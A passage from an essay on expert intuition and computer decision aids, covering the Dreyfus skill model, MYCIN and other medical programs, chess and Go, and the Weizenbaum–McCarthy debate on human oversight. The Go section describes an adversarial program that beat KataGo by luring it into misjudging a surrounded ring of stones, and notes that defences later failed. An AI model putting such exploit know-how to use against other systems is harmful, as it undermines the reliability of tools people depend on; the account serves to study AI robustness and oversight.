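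The brothers accepted that experts can be wrong and sometimes reflect. An expert with time to think can use what they called deliberative rationality, examining an intuition to test and perhaps improve it without going back to rules. They contrasted this with the calculative rationality of novices and competent performers, who work out an answer from separate facts.

The main danger they had in mind was tunnel vision. An expert may interpret an ambiguous event in one reasonable way, and that interpretation affects how the expert sees the next event. After several more events, the expert may hold a view of the situation that a different first interpretation would never have led to. To guard against this, the expert tries to see the situation in another way, or consults colleagues and takes their different views seriously.

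Stuart Dreyfus later developed the idea with the philosopher B. Scot Rousse. They call it perspectival deliberation in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021), which restores mastery as a final stage. An expert may weigh two intuitive readings of a situation by imagining where each would lead, or may notice a vague unease and turn to details that had seemed unimportant.

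Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is a fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949. Wagner Dodge was leading a crew of firefighters uphill through tall grass, with the flames about 200 yards behind and gaining. He stopped, lit a fire in the grass and told the others to lie down in the burnt patch. They thought he had lost his mind. Dodge survived in the ashes, two others escaped, and thirteen men died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge lost confidence in the climb and came to see the grass, which had only been slowing him down, as a way to escape. That is plausible, but he could also have quickly reasoned his way to the same action from what he knew about fuel and fire.

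An overseer could use a decision aid for this kind of checking, since an unexpected recommendation is a reason to look at the case again. But deliberative rationality uses one intuition to test another. The Pennsylvania parole board and the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied also had the chance to reconsider. A judge who wrongly believes that an out-of-state address is a danger sign will probably still believe it on reflection, unless shown how such defendants actually behaved.

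### Aids for experts and managers

The practical conclusion of the Dreyfus argument is that computers should help experts, not replace them. Hubert Dreyfus had already proposed a division of labour in 1965. A chess player would find the interesting part of the position, and a machine would count out the possible moves there. In business problems, such as allocating work in a machine shop, a person would structure the problem and a computer would work out the details.

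Dawes and his colleagues divided the work in almost the opposite way to the Dreyfus brothers, with people coding the facts and a formula reaching the overall conclusion. The brothers wrote that "in evaluating elements, experts have no expertise", because experience makes experts less concerned with separate facts. Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease is direct evidence against them, because the pathologists' ratings of separate features were useful and their overall verdicts were not. A driver on a curve may well be different, but the study shows that an organisation can't assume an expert's overall view is the valuable part of their judgement.

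In 1982 Stuart Dreyfus wrote a paper on the limits of modelling business expertise. He accepted that chess masters calculate several moves ahead, but warned against expecting skilled decision makers in other fields to do the same. A master can judge a future chess position intuitively because it is as complete as the present one, whereas a forecast of next year's market is not. So a program that projects sales under several plans gives an experienced manager much less to judge than a chess program gives a grandmaster.

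The brothers also worried that when several people have to agree on a decision, organisations want explicit reasons that everyone can discuss, which favours people who argue well over those who judge well. Their example is a ballistics expert who has compared thousands of bullets with gun barrels and is certain of a match. A jury will expect the expert to explain the match mark by mark, which may not be how the expert recognised it. They wanted organisations to identify people with intuitive expertise and give weight to their judgement and past record.

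Grove and Meehl also asked for a past record from clinicians who claim to be exceptions. Few professionals have one, and without it a manager cannot tell a confident expert with good intuitions from a confident expert with bad ones. Asking for reasons may then be the only check available.

In their 1980 report, the brothers advised designers of training equipment to avoid sophisticated aids that improve performance at one stage but keep the learner from reaching the next, or even push the learner back. They offered no data on this. If the brothers are right, a hospital that gives trainees a program more accurate than they are could gain accuracy now but have fewer people able to check the program later.

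### The Kaplan experiment

The brothers tested their claim about intuition on Julio Kaplan, a chess international master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. The adding was meant to leave no room for conscious analysis. According to Stuart Dreyfus, Kaplan "more than held his own" in a series of games and still played fluid, coordinated chess. Dreyfus compares this to a politician who could do sums while recognising faces in a receiving line.

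The experiment is weak evidence. It tested only one player, and the published account gives no score, no number of games, and no results for the same two players without the adding. Kaplan was already the stronger player. If he normally scored 65 percent and scored 55 percent while adding, he would have more than held his own and still lost most of his advantage. His opponent also had only five seconds a move and could not have calculated much.

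At most, the games show that a master can play well without much conscious calculation, which would surprise few chess players. They do not show that calculation adds little when there is time for it, and they do not rule out that Kaplan was unconsciously applying rules.

Stuart Dreyfus also cites a 2001 brain-imaging study in which amateurs and grandmasters showed bursts of activity in different regions during play. He admits that the study does not support the researchers' view that grandmasters retrieve stored patterns, but it does not support his own account either.

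### Gobet and Chassy's objections

The psychologist Fernand Gobet, who studies chess players, has been the model's most persistent critic. In *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), he and Chassy argue that Dreyfus and Simon both rightly put intuition at the centre of expertise, but that both theories have empirical weaknesses. The evidence for the five stages is mostly anecdotes and appeals to the reader's own experience of learning. Benner's research on nurses provides more direct support, but it relies on interviews, observation and personal histories. None of this evidence can easily show that learners move through five distinct stages rather than improving gradually.

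Gobet and Chassy prefer an account in which experts store familiar patterns, with open slots for the details that vary, and use them to guide a conscious search. In *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, they find data both for and against Benner's version of the model, and argue that perception and conscious problem solving are closely linked. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet also rejects the opposite extreme. The philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master Cory Evans hold that view, arguing that intuitive moves are rational because players can justify them.

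Gobet also charges that the brothers ignored evidence that experts calculate. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had shown in 1946 that strong chess players search through possible moves, and later researchers confirmed and extended his findings. In 2018 Gobet wrote that the Dreyfus theory conflicted with these data and with common sense.

Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature. They pointed out that the book's central claim, that experts do what normally works rather than solving problems or making decisions, is limited to "when things are proceeding normally". The book also has a section on deliberative rationality, in which a chess master calculates ahead and then judges the resulting positions intuitively. And Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot in his 1982 paper, where he argued that calculation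 is not crucial because strong masters still "perform at expert level" with ten seconds a move. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an expert in American chess rankings is one class below a master, so the sentence may mean that masters drop a whole class at that speed.

Gobet (2018) answered that the book contradicts itself on whether experts calculate when things are not normal, and does not explain when they do and when they don't. Rousse and Dreyfus's 2021 chapter supplies most of that explanation. In their account, experts fall back on rules and calculation when a situation is so new that they have no intuition about it, and use perspectival deliberation when they have an intuition and time to question it.

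This removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test. If experts count as being in a normal situation whenever they act at once, and in a new one whenever they stop to calculate, no observation of them could prove the theory wrong. A test would need a way to tell which cases are normal before seeing what the expert does. An overseer has the same problem, since the cases in which the expert most needs to stop and think may look normal.

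### Neural networks

In 1979 the brothers had to explain how a brain could recognise a situation without analysing its features, and they suggested that it might work like a hologram, an optical recording that can match one pattern against another all at once. In the 1980s they found a better candidate in neural networks, which adjust the connections between many simple units until they give the right answers to a set of examples, without anyone having to state a rule.

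Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay from the late 1980s, treat the renewed interest in neural networks as the revival of a research programme that the field had abandoned too soon. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had trained simple networks to classify patterns in the 1950s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who directed an MIT laboratory that worked on rule-based programs, then published a mathematical study of the limits of single-layer networks. The proofs were correct, but many researchers wrongly took them to apply to all networks, and Rosenblatt lost his funding. The brothers thought that if larger networks succeeded, they might show that Rosenblatt and the philosophers Martin Heidegger and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein had been right that people act intelligently without a theory of the world.

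The Dreyfus brothers doubted, however, that neural networks would acquire common sense. A network has to generalise from its training examples to new cases of the same type, but the examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type. Similarly, every number sequence in an intelligence test has more than one possible continuation, but most people share a sense of which one is reasonable. The brothers argued that a network would share that sense only if it had human needs and emotions and something like a human body. Hubert Dreyfus still held these doubts in the 1992 edition of his best-known book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

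This prediction has not held up well. In 1979 the brothers listed recognising faces, reading handwriting and understanding simple children's stories as things that formal computer models could not do, and neural networks now do all three. Networks without bodies or needs also translate, hold conversations and answer ordinary questions about everyday life. These networks learned from an enormous quantity of text and pictures produced by people with bodies, so the brothers may have been right that common sense comes from having a body and needs, but wrong that a machine must have them to acquire it. They were right that written rules would not give machines common sense.

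Networks that learn without stated rules are also hard to inspect. The brothers discussed a small network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched human concepts such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing a person could name, and training on one more example could change what some units responded to. Doctors who doubted an expert system's recommendation could at least read its rules, but a network has no such rules to read.

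## From 1972 on: medical programs, chess and Go as tests

The Dreyfus brothers held that a program built from experts' rules would be competent at best. The best-known attempt to do better was MYCIN, which a Stanford University group developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. Doctors had to choose the drugs before the laboratory identified the microbe, which took a day or two.

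MYCIN had about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford group's own account. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. One rule in it, number 578, was the work of Victor Yu, a physician on the project. In plain English it runs:

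If a patient with serious burns has bacterial meningitis, and no organisms were visible in the stained sample of spinal fluid, there is suggestive evidence (0.5) that *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the causes.

The program worked backwards from its goal, which was a treatment:

1. To choose a treatment it needed a list of likely organisms, so it looked up the rules that could add an organism to the list.
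2. It checked the conditions of each rule. If another rule could settle a condition, it tried that rule, and otherwise it put a question to the doctor. Rule 578 is the reason the session includes a question about burns.
3. It combined the strengths of all the rules that pointed to the same organism. Two rules of 0.5 give 0.75, because the second closes half of the remaining gap to certainty.
4. A separate procedure looked for the fewest suitable drugs that would cover the list. For this patient it chose ampicillin and gentamicin against four bacteria.

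The doctor could type "WHY" at any question and see the rule behind it, so MYCIN was not opaque in the way a neural network is. The strengths of its rules came from specialists' estimates, not from counts of past patients. Two members of the group varied these estimates widely and found that the program's decisions changed very little, so the estimates hardly needed to be exact. Dawes had similarly found that crude weights predict almost as well as the best ones.

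### Ten cases of meningitis

In two early tests, specialists who knew they were judging a program approved of about 75 percent of its advice, short of the 90 percent the group had wanted. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the same account, quotes one specialist's complaint that a doctor would have to see such a patient to judge. The group could not tell how much of the disapproval was due to the advice and how much to feelings about computers, and it did not know what score a human specialist would get.

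The third test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), answered both questions. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case, based on a written summary. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

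| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
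| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 favourable ratings, but the next prescriber received 50. The test used only ten cases, so replacing one patient could have reversed that order. The gap between MYCIN and the student is much harder to attribute to chance.

The evaluators also often disagreed. On average, two of them gave the same verdict on 59 percent of the prescriptions. They accepted a little over half of all the prescriptions, so random verdicts at that rate would have agreed about 50 percent of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither acceptance nor rejection had a two-thirds majority. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as four evaluators did, and failed the case because the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. Such disagreement pulls all the scores towards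 the middle and hides real differences between good prescribers.

When the Stanford group scored the evaluators' treatments by the same method, the evaluators averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored above every prescriber in the original test. They may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Still, the safest reading is that MYCIN performed like a good specialist at a leading hospital, not better than the best specialists in the country.

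Rules collected from experts produced treatments that other experts accepted as often as those of experienced specialists, and more than twice as often as a student's. This is better than "competent", so the brothers' prediction failed on this task. Their objection that such tests restrict experts to the program's data applies here, because the specialists had only a written summary. The doctors who had examined the patients scored slightly higher than the average Stanford specialist (57.5 percent against 55.5), but this does not show how much the examination helped, because the evaluators also had only the summary and might have rejected a treatment that made sense at the bedside. Somebody with clinical training had also already examined each patient and decided what to write down, so the test covered combining facts but not collecting them.

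The test also differed from those Meehl reviewed, which compared predictions with what happened. The Stanford group used expert opinion as the standard, because patients sometimes die after the best treatment and recover after a poor one. If MYCIN and the evaluators made the same mistake, the program got credit for it.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

A program that learned from outcomes had already beaten doctors by a wider margin. In 1971 Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues studied 304 patients who arrived at one hospital with sudden abdominal pain. The program stored how often each symptom occurred in each of seven conditions, and used Bayes's theorem to calculate how far a symptom should shift the probability of each condition. Of the 304 patients, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had pain with no serious cause. Suppose a symptom occurs in 70 percent of the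 first group and 20 percent of the second. It is 3.5 times as common in appendicitis, so it raises the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain from 85 to 149 to about 2 to 1. The program repeated this step for every symptom.

The program used the findings that a registrar, a surgeon in training, recorded on first seeing each patient, and the doctors in charge did not see its answers. It diagnosed 91.8 percent of the patients correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor on each case. The program's errors included eight patients whose conditions were not on its list. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors recognised 75. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients who had no serious condition, and the senior doctors did so in 27.

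When the series grew to 552 patients, the doctors improved during the study. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 percent to 4 percent, then rose back towards 36 percent after the trial ended.

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tried to separate the causes of this improvement in a much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, which followed 16,737 patients at eight British centres before and after the system was introduced. The first doctor's diagnosis was right for 45.6 percent of patients before and 65.3 percent after. At some of the hospitals, one group of doctors received only a standard form listing what to ask and record, and their accuracy rose to 56.7 percent. Doctors who had both the form and a computer reached 64.8 percent. So more than half of the gain came from the form. The rest seems to have come from the program, although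 other changes in the hospitals between the two periods may have contributed.

The program's own accuracy in the eight-centre study was only 68.2 percent, far below the 91.8 percent in Leeds. That figure excludes patients whose diagnosis the doctor thought obvious, and including them raises it only to slightly above 70 percent. Junior doctors had collected most of the facts this time. The program did worse still in Scotland, where Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. It was right 48 to 59 percent of the time, against 65 percent for the doctors. An amended version reached 56 to 62 percent. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The Leeds result was valid for one hospital, which had its own patients and a careful way of taking histories.

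### INTERNIST-I and the "Greek oracle"

Both of these programs covered a small area of medicine, whereas INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a physician whom colleagues consulted on their hardest cases, led the work of compiling profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile listed the disease's findings, with one number for how strongly each finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. The program scored a disease by adding points for the findings it explained and subtracting points for expected findings that were absent and for findings it left unexplained. It settled on a disease when that disease's score was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor's.

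*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts whom the journal had invited to discuss the cases found 35. The program made 11 wrong diagnoses, and the doctors and the experts made 13 each.

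The choice of cases favoured the program, because the group used only the 19 of 42 cases in which the program's files covered every major diagnosis. Its most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it attributed low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure, when low potassium helps to bring on that disorder and needed its own explanation. It also could not take into account the order in which symptoms had appeared. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

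MYCIN passed its test but was never used on a hospital ward. The group planned a trial there but never ran it, and stopped developing the medical rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of them about results already stored on another computer in the same building. The doctor could not enter a key fact until the program asked for it. The program ran only on expensive research machines, covered few infections, and lost its medical funding. The doctors at Stanford, a teaching hospital, either did not need its help or did not want it. The group admitted that it had been naive to expect good performance alone to win users.

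MYCIN also lacked knowledge that no specialist would have thought to include. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told it that a sample from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted this.

Miller and Masarie, who had both worked on INTERNIST-I, argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that doctors were reluctant to use such programs because of the early designers' ambitious model. Under that model, the doctor gives the program the facts and waits for an answer, as Greeks once brought questions to a priestess at Delphi. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010), Miller recalls that one case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, and notes that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when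 a case is hard.

Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference, kept the disease profiles and let the doctor choose the question. A doctor could ask which findings best confirm lupus, or which diseases fit a fever with a heart murmur and an enlarged spleen. A doctor who suspected a disease could enter it and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were missing, and what to check next. This is close to how the Dreyfus brothers wanted aids to be used, and it takes seconds or minutes.

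The argument against the oracle model explains why doctors did not use these programs, but it does not show that a doctor steering a program reaches better diagnoses than the program alone. In the trials of the abdominal-pain program, people mainly needed to record facts well. Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that there was still no single diagnostic system in widespread use, though simple ones had become common.

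### Chess

Chess results are easy to judge, because the facts are on the board and everyone accepts the outcome. Hubert Dreyfus had ridiculed the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His opponents in artificial intelligence were delighted, but Dreyfus maintained that he had only reported how badly programs played at the time. The game is poor evidence about expertise either way, because Dreyfus was an amateur and Mac Hack played like a modest club player.

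In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine could examine up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters, which was not how the Dreyfus brothers thought masters play.

Kasparov also had trouble interpreting Deep Blue's play. Late in the first game, the program made a strange rook move that served no purpose. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made it choose a move at random, and that Kasparov's side had taken the move as a sign of very deep calculation. If the strongest player in the world could mistake a bug for insight, ordinary people overseeing opaque systems are likely to do the same.

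A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each consulted a computer program during the games. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs had removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation, which narrowed the gap between him and a slightly weaker player.

In freestyle chess, which became popular online in 2005, teams could combine people and programs in any way. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big tournament with several ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player. The amateurs were skilled at getting their programs to examine the right positions deeply, which is closer to judging the aid than to judging the position. If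 such a team also outperforms its programs working alone, it shows complementarity, meaning that person and machine together do better than either would separately. Researchers now look for this in medicine.

One tournament could have been luck, but later research supports part of Kasparov's conclusion. The management scholars Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared ordinary, freestyle and program-only tournaments and found that the skills that win freestyle games were unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

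It is uncertain when human partners stopped making chess programs stronger. In a 2014 freestyle event, teams that included people won 53 games and programs alone won 42, but these totals mean little without the number of games each side played. In a 2017 event, a program without a partner reportedly finished first. Correspondence chess allows players to use programs and gives them days for each move. Most games in its recent world championship finals have ended in draws, so whatever the best human partners still add seldom decides a game. None of these results comes from a controlled comparison, which would test the same program on the same hardware with and without a person. The evidence is consistent with human partners still helping in 2005 but adding little, perhaps nothing, by the late 2010s.

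That decline is unsurprising, because a human partner who overrides the program's choice of move has to be right more than half the time for the overrides to help. The leading programs now have ratings about 700 points above the best human player's. Human and program ratings come from separate pools, but taken at face value, the gap means that the best human would score fewer than two points in 100 games against a leading program.

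### Go

Deep Blue's method did not work well for Go, because a player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network, trained on millions of positions from human games, to pick out moves worth considering, and another to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. It then checked their output by searching through possible continuations. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one.

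This was much nearer to the brothers' picture of an expert who sees what to do. DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games. Without search, its network rated 3,055, close to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0 in 2015. With search it rated 5,185. Trained recognition alone reached professional level, and calculation added more than 2,000 points. That supports Gobet's view that both matter, at least for this kind of player.

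Lee won only the fourth game, after playing an unexpected move. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimated chance of winning stayed at 70 percent for about eight moves, then fell sharply. At the time this looked like a weakness that more training would remove, and the next version won 60 online games in a row against top players.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs beat it easily. It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

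Human players could learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it without a computer's help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. The attack also worked on other leading programs. The developer of KataGo then trained the program on such positions, but in 2024 members of the same group reported that newly trained attacking programs could still beat it and two other defended versions, mostly with variations on the ring.

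A program with high average performance can therefore still make errors that a beginner would avoid. Programs that learn by playing themselves rarely meet positions that neither side would choose, so an error in those positions can survive millions of games. A tired doctor makes different mistakes on different days, but the program repeats its error whenever the pattern appears. Similar programs fail on the same pattern, so a second program may be no use as a check.

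A human overseer can help most with errors of this kind, provided that the overseer knows the pattern. Suppose a program is right on 980 of 1,000 cases and all 20 errors share a recognisable feature, which also occurs in five cases that the program gets right. An overseer who overrides only those 25 answers fixes 20 errors and introduces five, which raises the total to 995. If the 20 errors were scattered, the same person would probably do harm. But thousands of people used KataGo for years without noticing the ring, until a program built to look for failures revealed it. The attackers also had to steer the game towards the pattern. Nobody is usually trying to do that in a hospital, so such failures may be much rarer there and harder to discover.

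General-purpose AI systems have since reached expert level outside board games, in work with no fixed list of answers. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics right, and that several correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

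## From 1976 on: whether people should decide even when computers are more accurate

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that comparing the accuracy of experts with that of formulas and programs does not settle who should decide. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of his experience with ELIZA, a program he had written in the 1960s to hold typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. Users felt that it understood them. *From judgment to calculation* (Gill, 2019) recounts that some psychiatrists wanted to use such programs at hospitals short of therapists, hoping that one computer could handle several hundred patients an hour.

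Weizenbaum was thinking mainly of judges and psychiatrists. He accepted that computers could make their decisions and would sometimes be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He distinguished deciding, which can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement and can include emotions and other things that can't be expressed as numbers. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture from the University of St Andrews, adds battlefield planning to his examples. That case is less useful here, because Weizenbaum also objected to much of what the American military did, whoever planned it. He agreed that the work of courts and therapists should be done, and disputed only who should do it.

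Part of Weizenbaum's argument depends on the limits of computers. He wrote that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). The word "now" leaves open the possibility of giving such tasks to a wiser machine. He also thought that some knowledge comes only from having a human body and from being treated as human by other people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he said he could see no bound on how intelligent a computer might become, but that its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human matters.

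The other objections would apply even to a perfect machine. Weizenbaum opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. He compared these patients to surgeons who, after years of cutting and sewing, see everyone as an object, including themselves.

The weakest step in Weizenbaum's argument is his claim that computers decide on bases no human should accept, which he asserted more than he argued for. The Pennsylvania parole formula used a prisoner's offence, convictions and prison record, which any interviewer would also consider. Some of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied jailed low-risk defendants because an earlier, unrelated case was fresh in their minds, which is a basis nobody should accept.

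### McCarthy's reply and the cost of errors

John McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review, and made his best argument in the exchange that followed. Weizenbaum had pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy (1976) answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that an operation which destroys essential parts of a personality is no cure. By the same reasoning, if talking to a machine teaches patients to think of themselves as objects, that is a side effect that a trial can test for. McCarthy asked whether trying to make a computer psychiatrist would be immoral if its makers took medicine's usual precautions in testing for benefits and side effects. He knew of no existing program he would support, and thought the work premature.

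McCarthy also rejected the idea that a computer's different experience must keep it from understanding people. He pointed out that people who are deaf, mute and blind still arrive at a view of the world much like everyone else's. But they have human bodies and grew up among people who treated them as human, so the example is weak evidence against Weizenbaum's claim. Today's language models are a better example for McCarthy, because they learned from human writing without a human body or upbringing. He also thought that when a program with wrong assumptions gives a wrong answer, the fault lies in the assumptions and not in rationality.

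The geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised a similar question in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the New York Times Book Review accepted but apparently never printed. He wondered whether ELIZA's users were confused, or knew that they were at best talking to themselves and found it useful, as they might find a book useful. But he shared Weizenbaum's fear that people would hand over their responsibility for moral decisions to machines out of laziness.

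A trial could answer McCarthy's question about patients, but it could not detect what Weizenbaum feared most, a change in how a whole culture sees human beings, because the patients in both arms live in the same culture. His fear is therefore hard to test. It could still be right, but a society that acted on it might give up an effective treatment to avoid a harm nobody can measure.

Psychologists had already faced the charge of dehumanising people over much simpler tools. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in their 1989 *Science* article that clinicians who make this charge give little thought to the harm done by the extra errors of clinical judgement. Goldberg's rule, for example, misclassified nearly 70 fewer of the 861 patients than the average psychologist did. In 1979 Dawes had described overhearing a young woman at a fair in Los Angeles complain that a psychology department had rejected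 her on mere numbers, without an interview. She asked how they could tell what she was like. Dawes's answer was that they couldn't, and that an interview would not have told them either, whereas her grades recorded more than three years of work.

This reply is strong where the formula is clearly more accurate. In just over half the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, it was not clearly more accurate. In such cases, a patient who prefers a human decision can have one without a clear increase in errors, and the only remaining drawback is that it costs more money.

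### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Weizenbaum had raised another worry in 1972. Once a computer decides, he wrote, "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", and nobody has a basis for challenging it. That gives two reasons to involve people, to answer for the decision and to hear appeals. Defenders of human discretion add that someone should weigh values the designers left out of the system, such as concern for what jail does to a defendant's children.

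It is easy to assume that any person in the process provides all of this, including one who accepts nearly every recommendation. (A high acceptance rate is not a fault in itself. With a system that is right 98 percent of the time, a perfect overseer would accept 98 percent of its recommendations. The trouble starts when the overseer would have accepted the other 2 percent as well.)

A person who answers for a decision must be able to explain it and must have been free to decide otherwise. Someone who signs whatever the system recommends can take the blame but can only explain that the system recommended it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Beebe, the oncology nurse, feared discipline if she overrode the sepsis alert and was wrong, yet she could not see why the alert had gone off. The manager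 who bought the system, knew its error rate and approved the alert threshold has much more to answer for. An organisation can name that manager as responsible without having someone review each recommendation.

An appeal needs a person, or at least somebody who can change a decision in response to new facts. But that person doesn't need to review every case, and this greatly changes the effect of overriding. In the earlier example, an overseer who overrode 60 percent of a formula's errors and 10 percent of its right answers reduced a very good formula from 980 right answers in 1,000 to 894. If the same overseer sees only the cases in which somebody objects, and all 20 people whom the formula got wrong object, along with 40 whom it got right, the overseer corrects 12 errors and introduces four, which leaves 988 right. If only half of the wrongly judged people object, the total is still 982.

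Appeals improve decisions because the people affected often know that a record is out of date or a fact is missing. But appeals are biased towards correcting refusals, since applicants don't appeal against loans they should never have received. People with little time or confidence may not appeal at all. If an official rejects nearly every appeal unread, applicants don't get a hearing, even if the office sends them letters.

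A person's values have almost no effect on decisions if they almost always accept the computer's advice. Designers can build some values into the system beforehand. For example, a court can decide how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one crime, much as the Denver policymakers chose what a police bullet should do. Mercy towards one unusual defendant is harder to write down in advance, and here a person with real discretion can do something that a formula cannot. But discretion also lets in prejudice. The less accurate group of bail judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

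None of this addresses Weizenbaum's fear that people will feel treated as objects. A signature from an official who has not read the file would hardly reassure them, and might also deceive them.

### What European law requires

The European Union put a version of these reasons into its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them as seriously, as the refusal of a loan might. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include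 its own safeguards.

The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having a clerk click "approve". European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2018 guidance, stating that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau calculated a score and a bank made the lending decision, but the court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Courts can therefore examine whether the person contributes anything to the decision, though the Court of Justice set no acceptance rate above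 which a decision counts as automated.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 that would let companies automate a contract decision even when a person could make it. The proposal was separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026.

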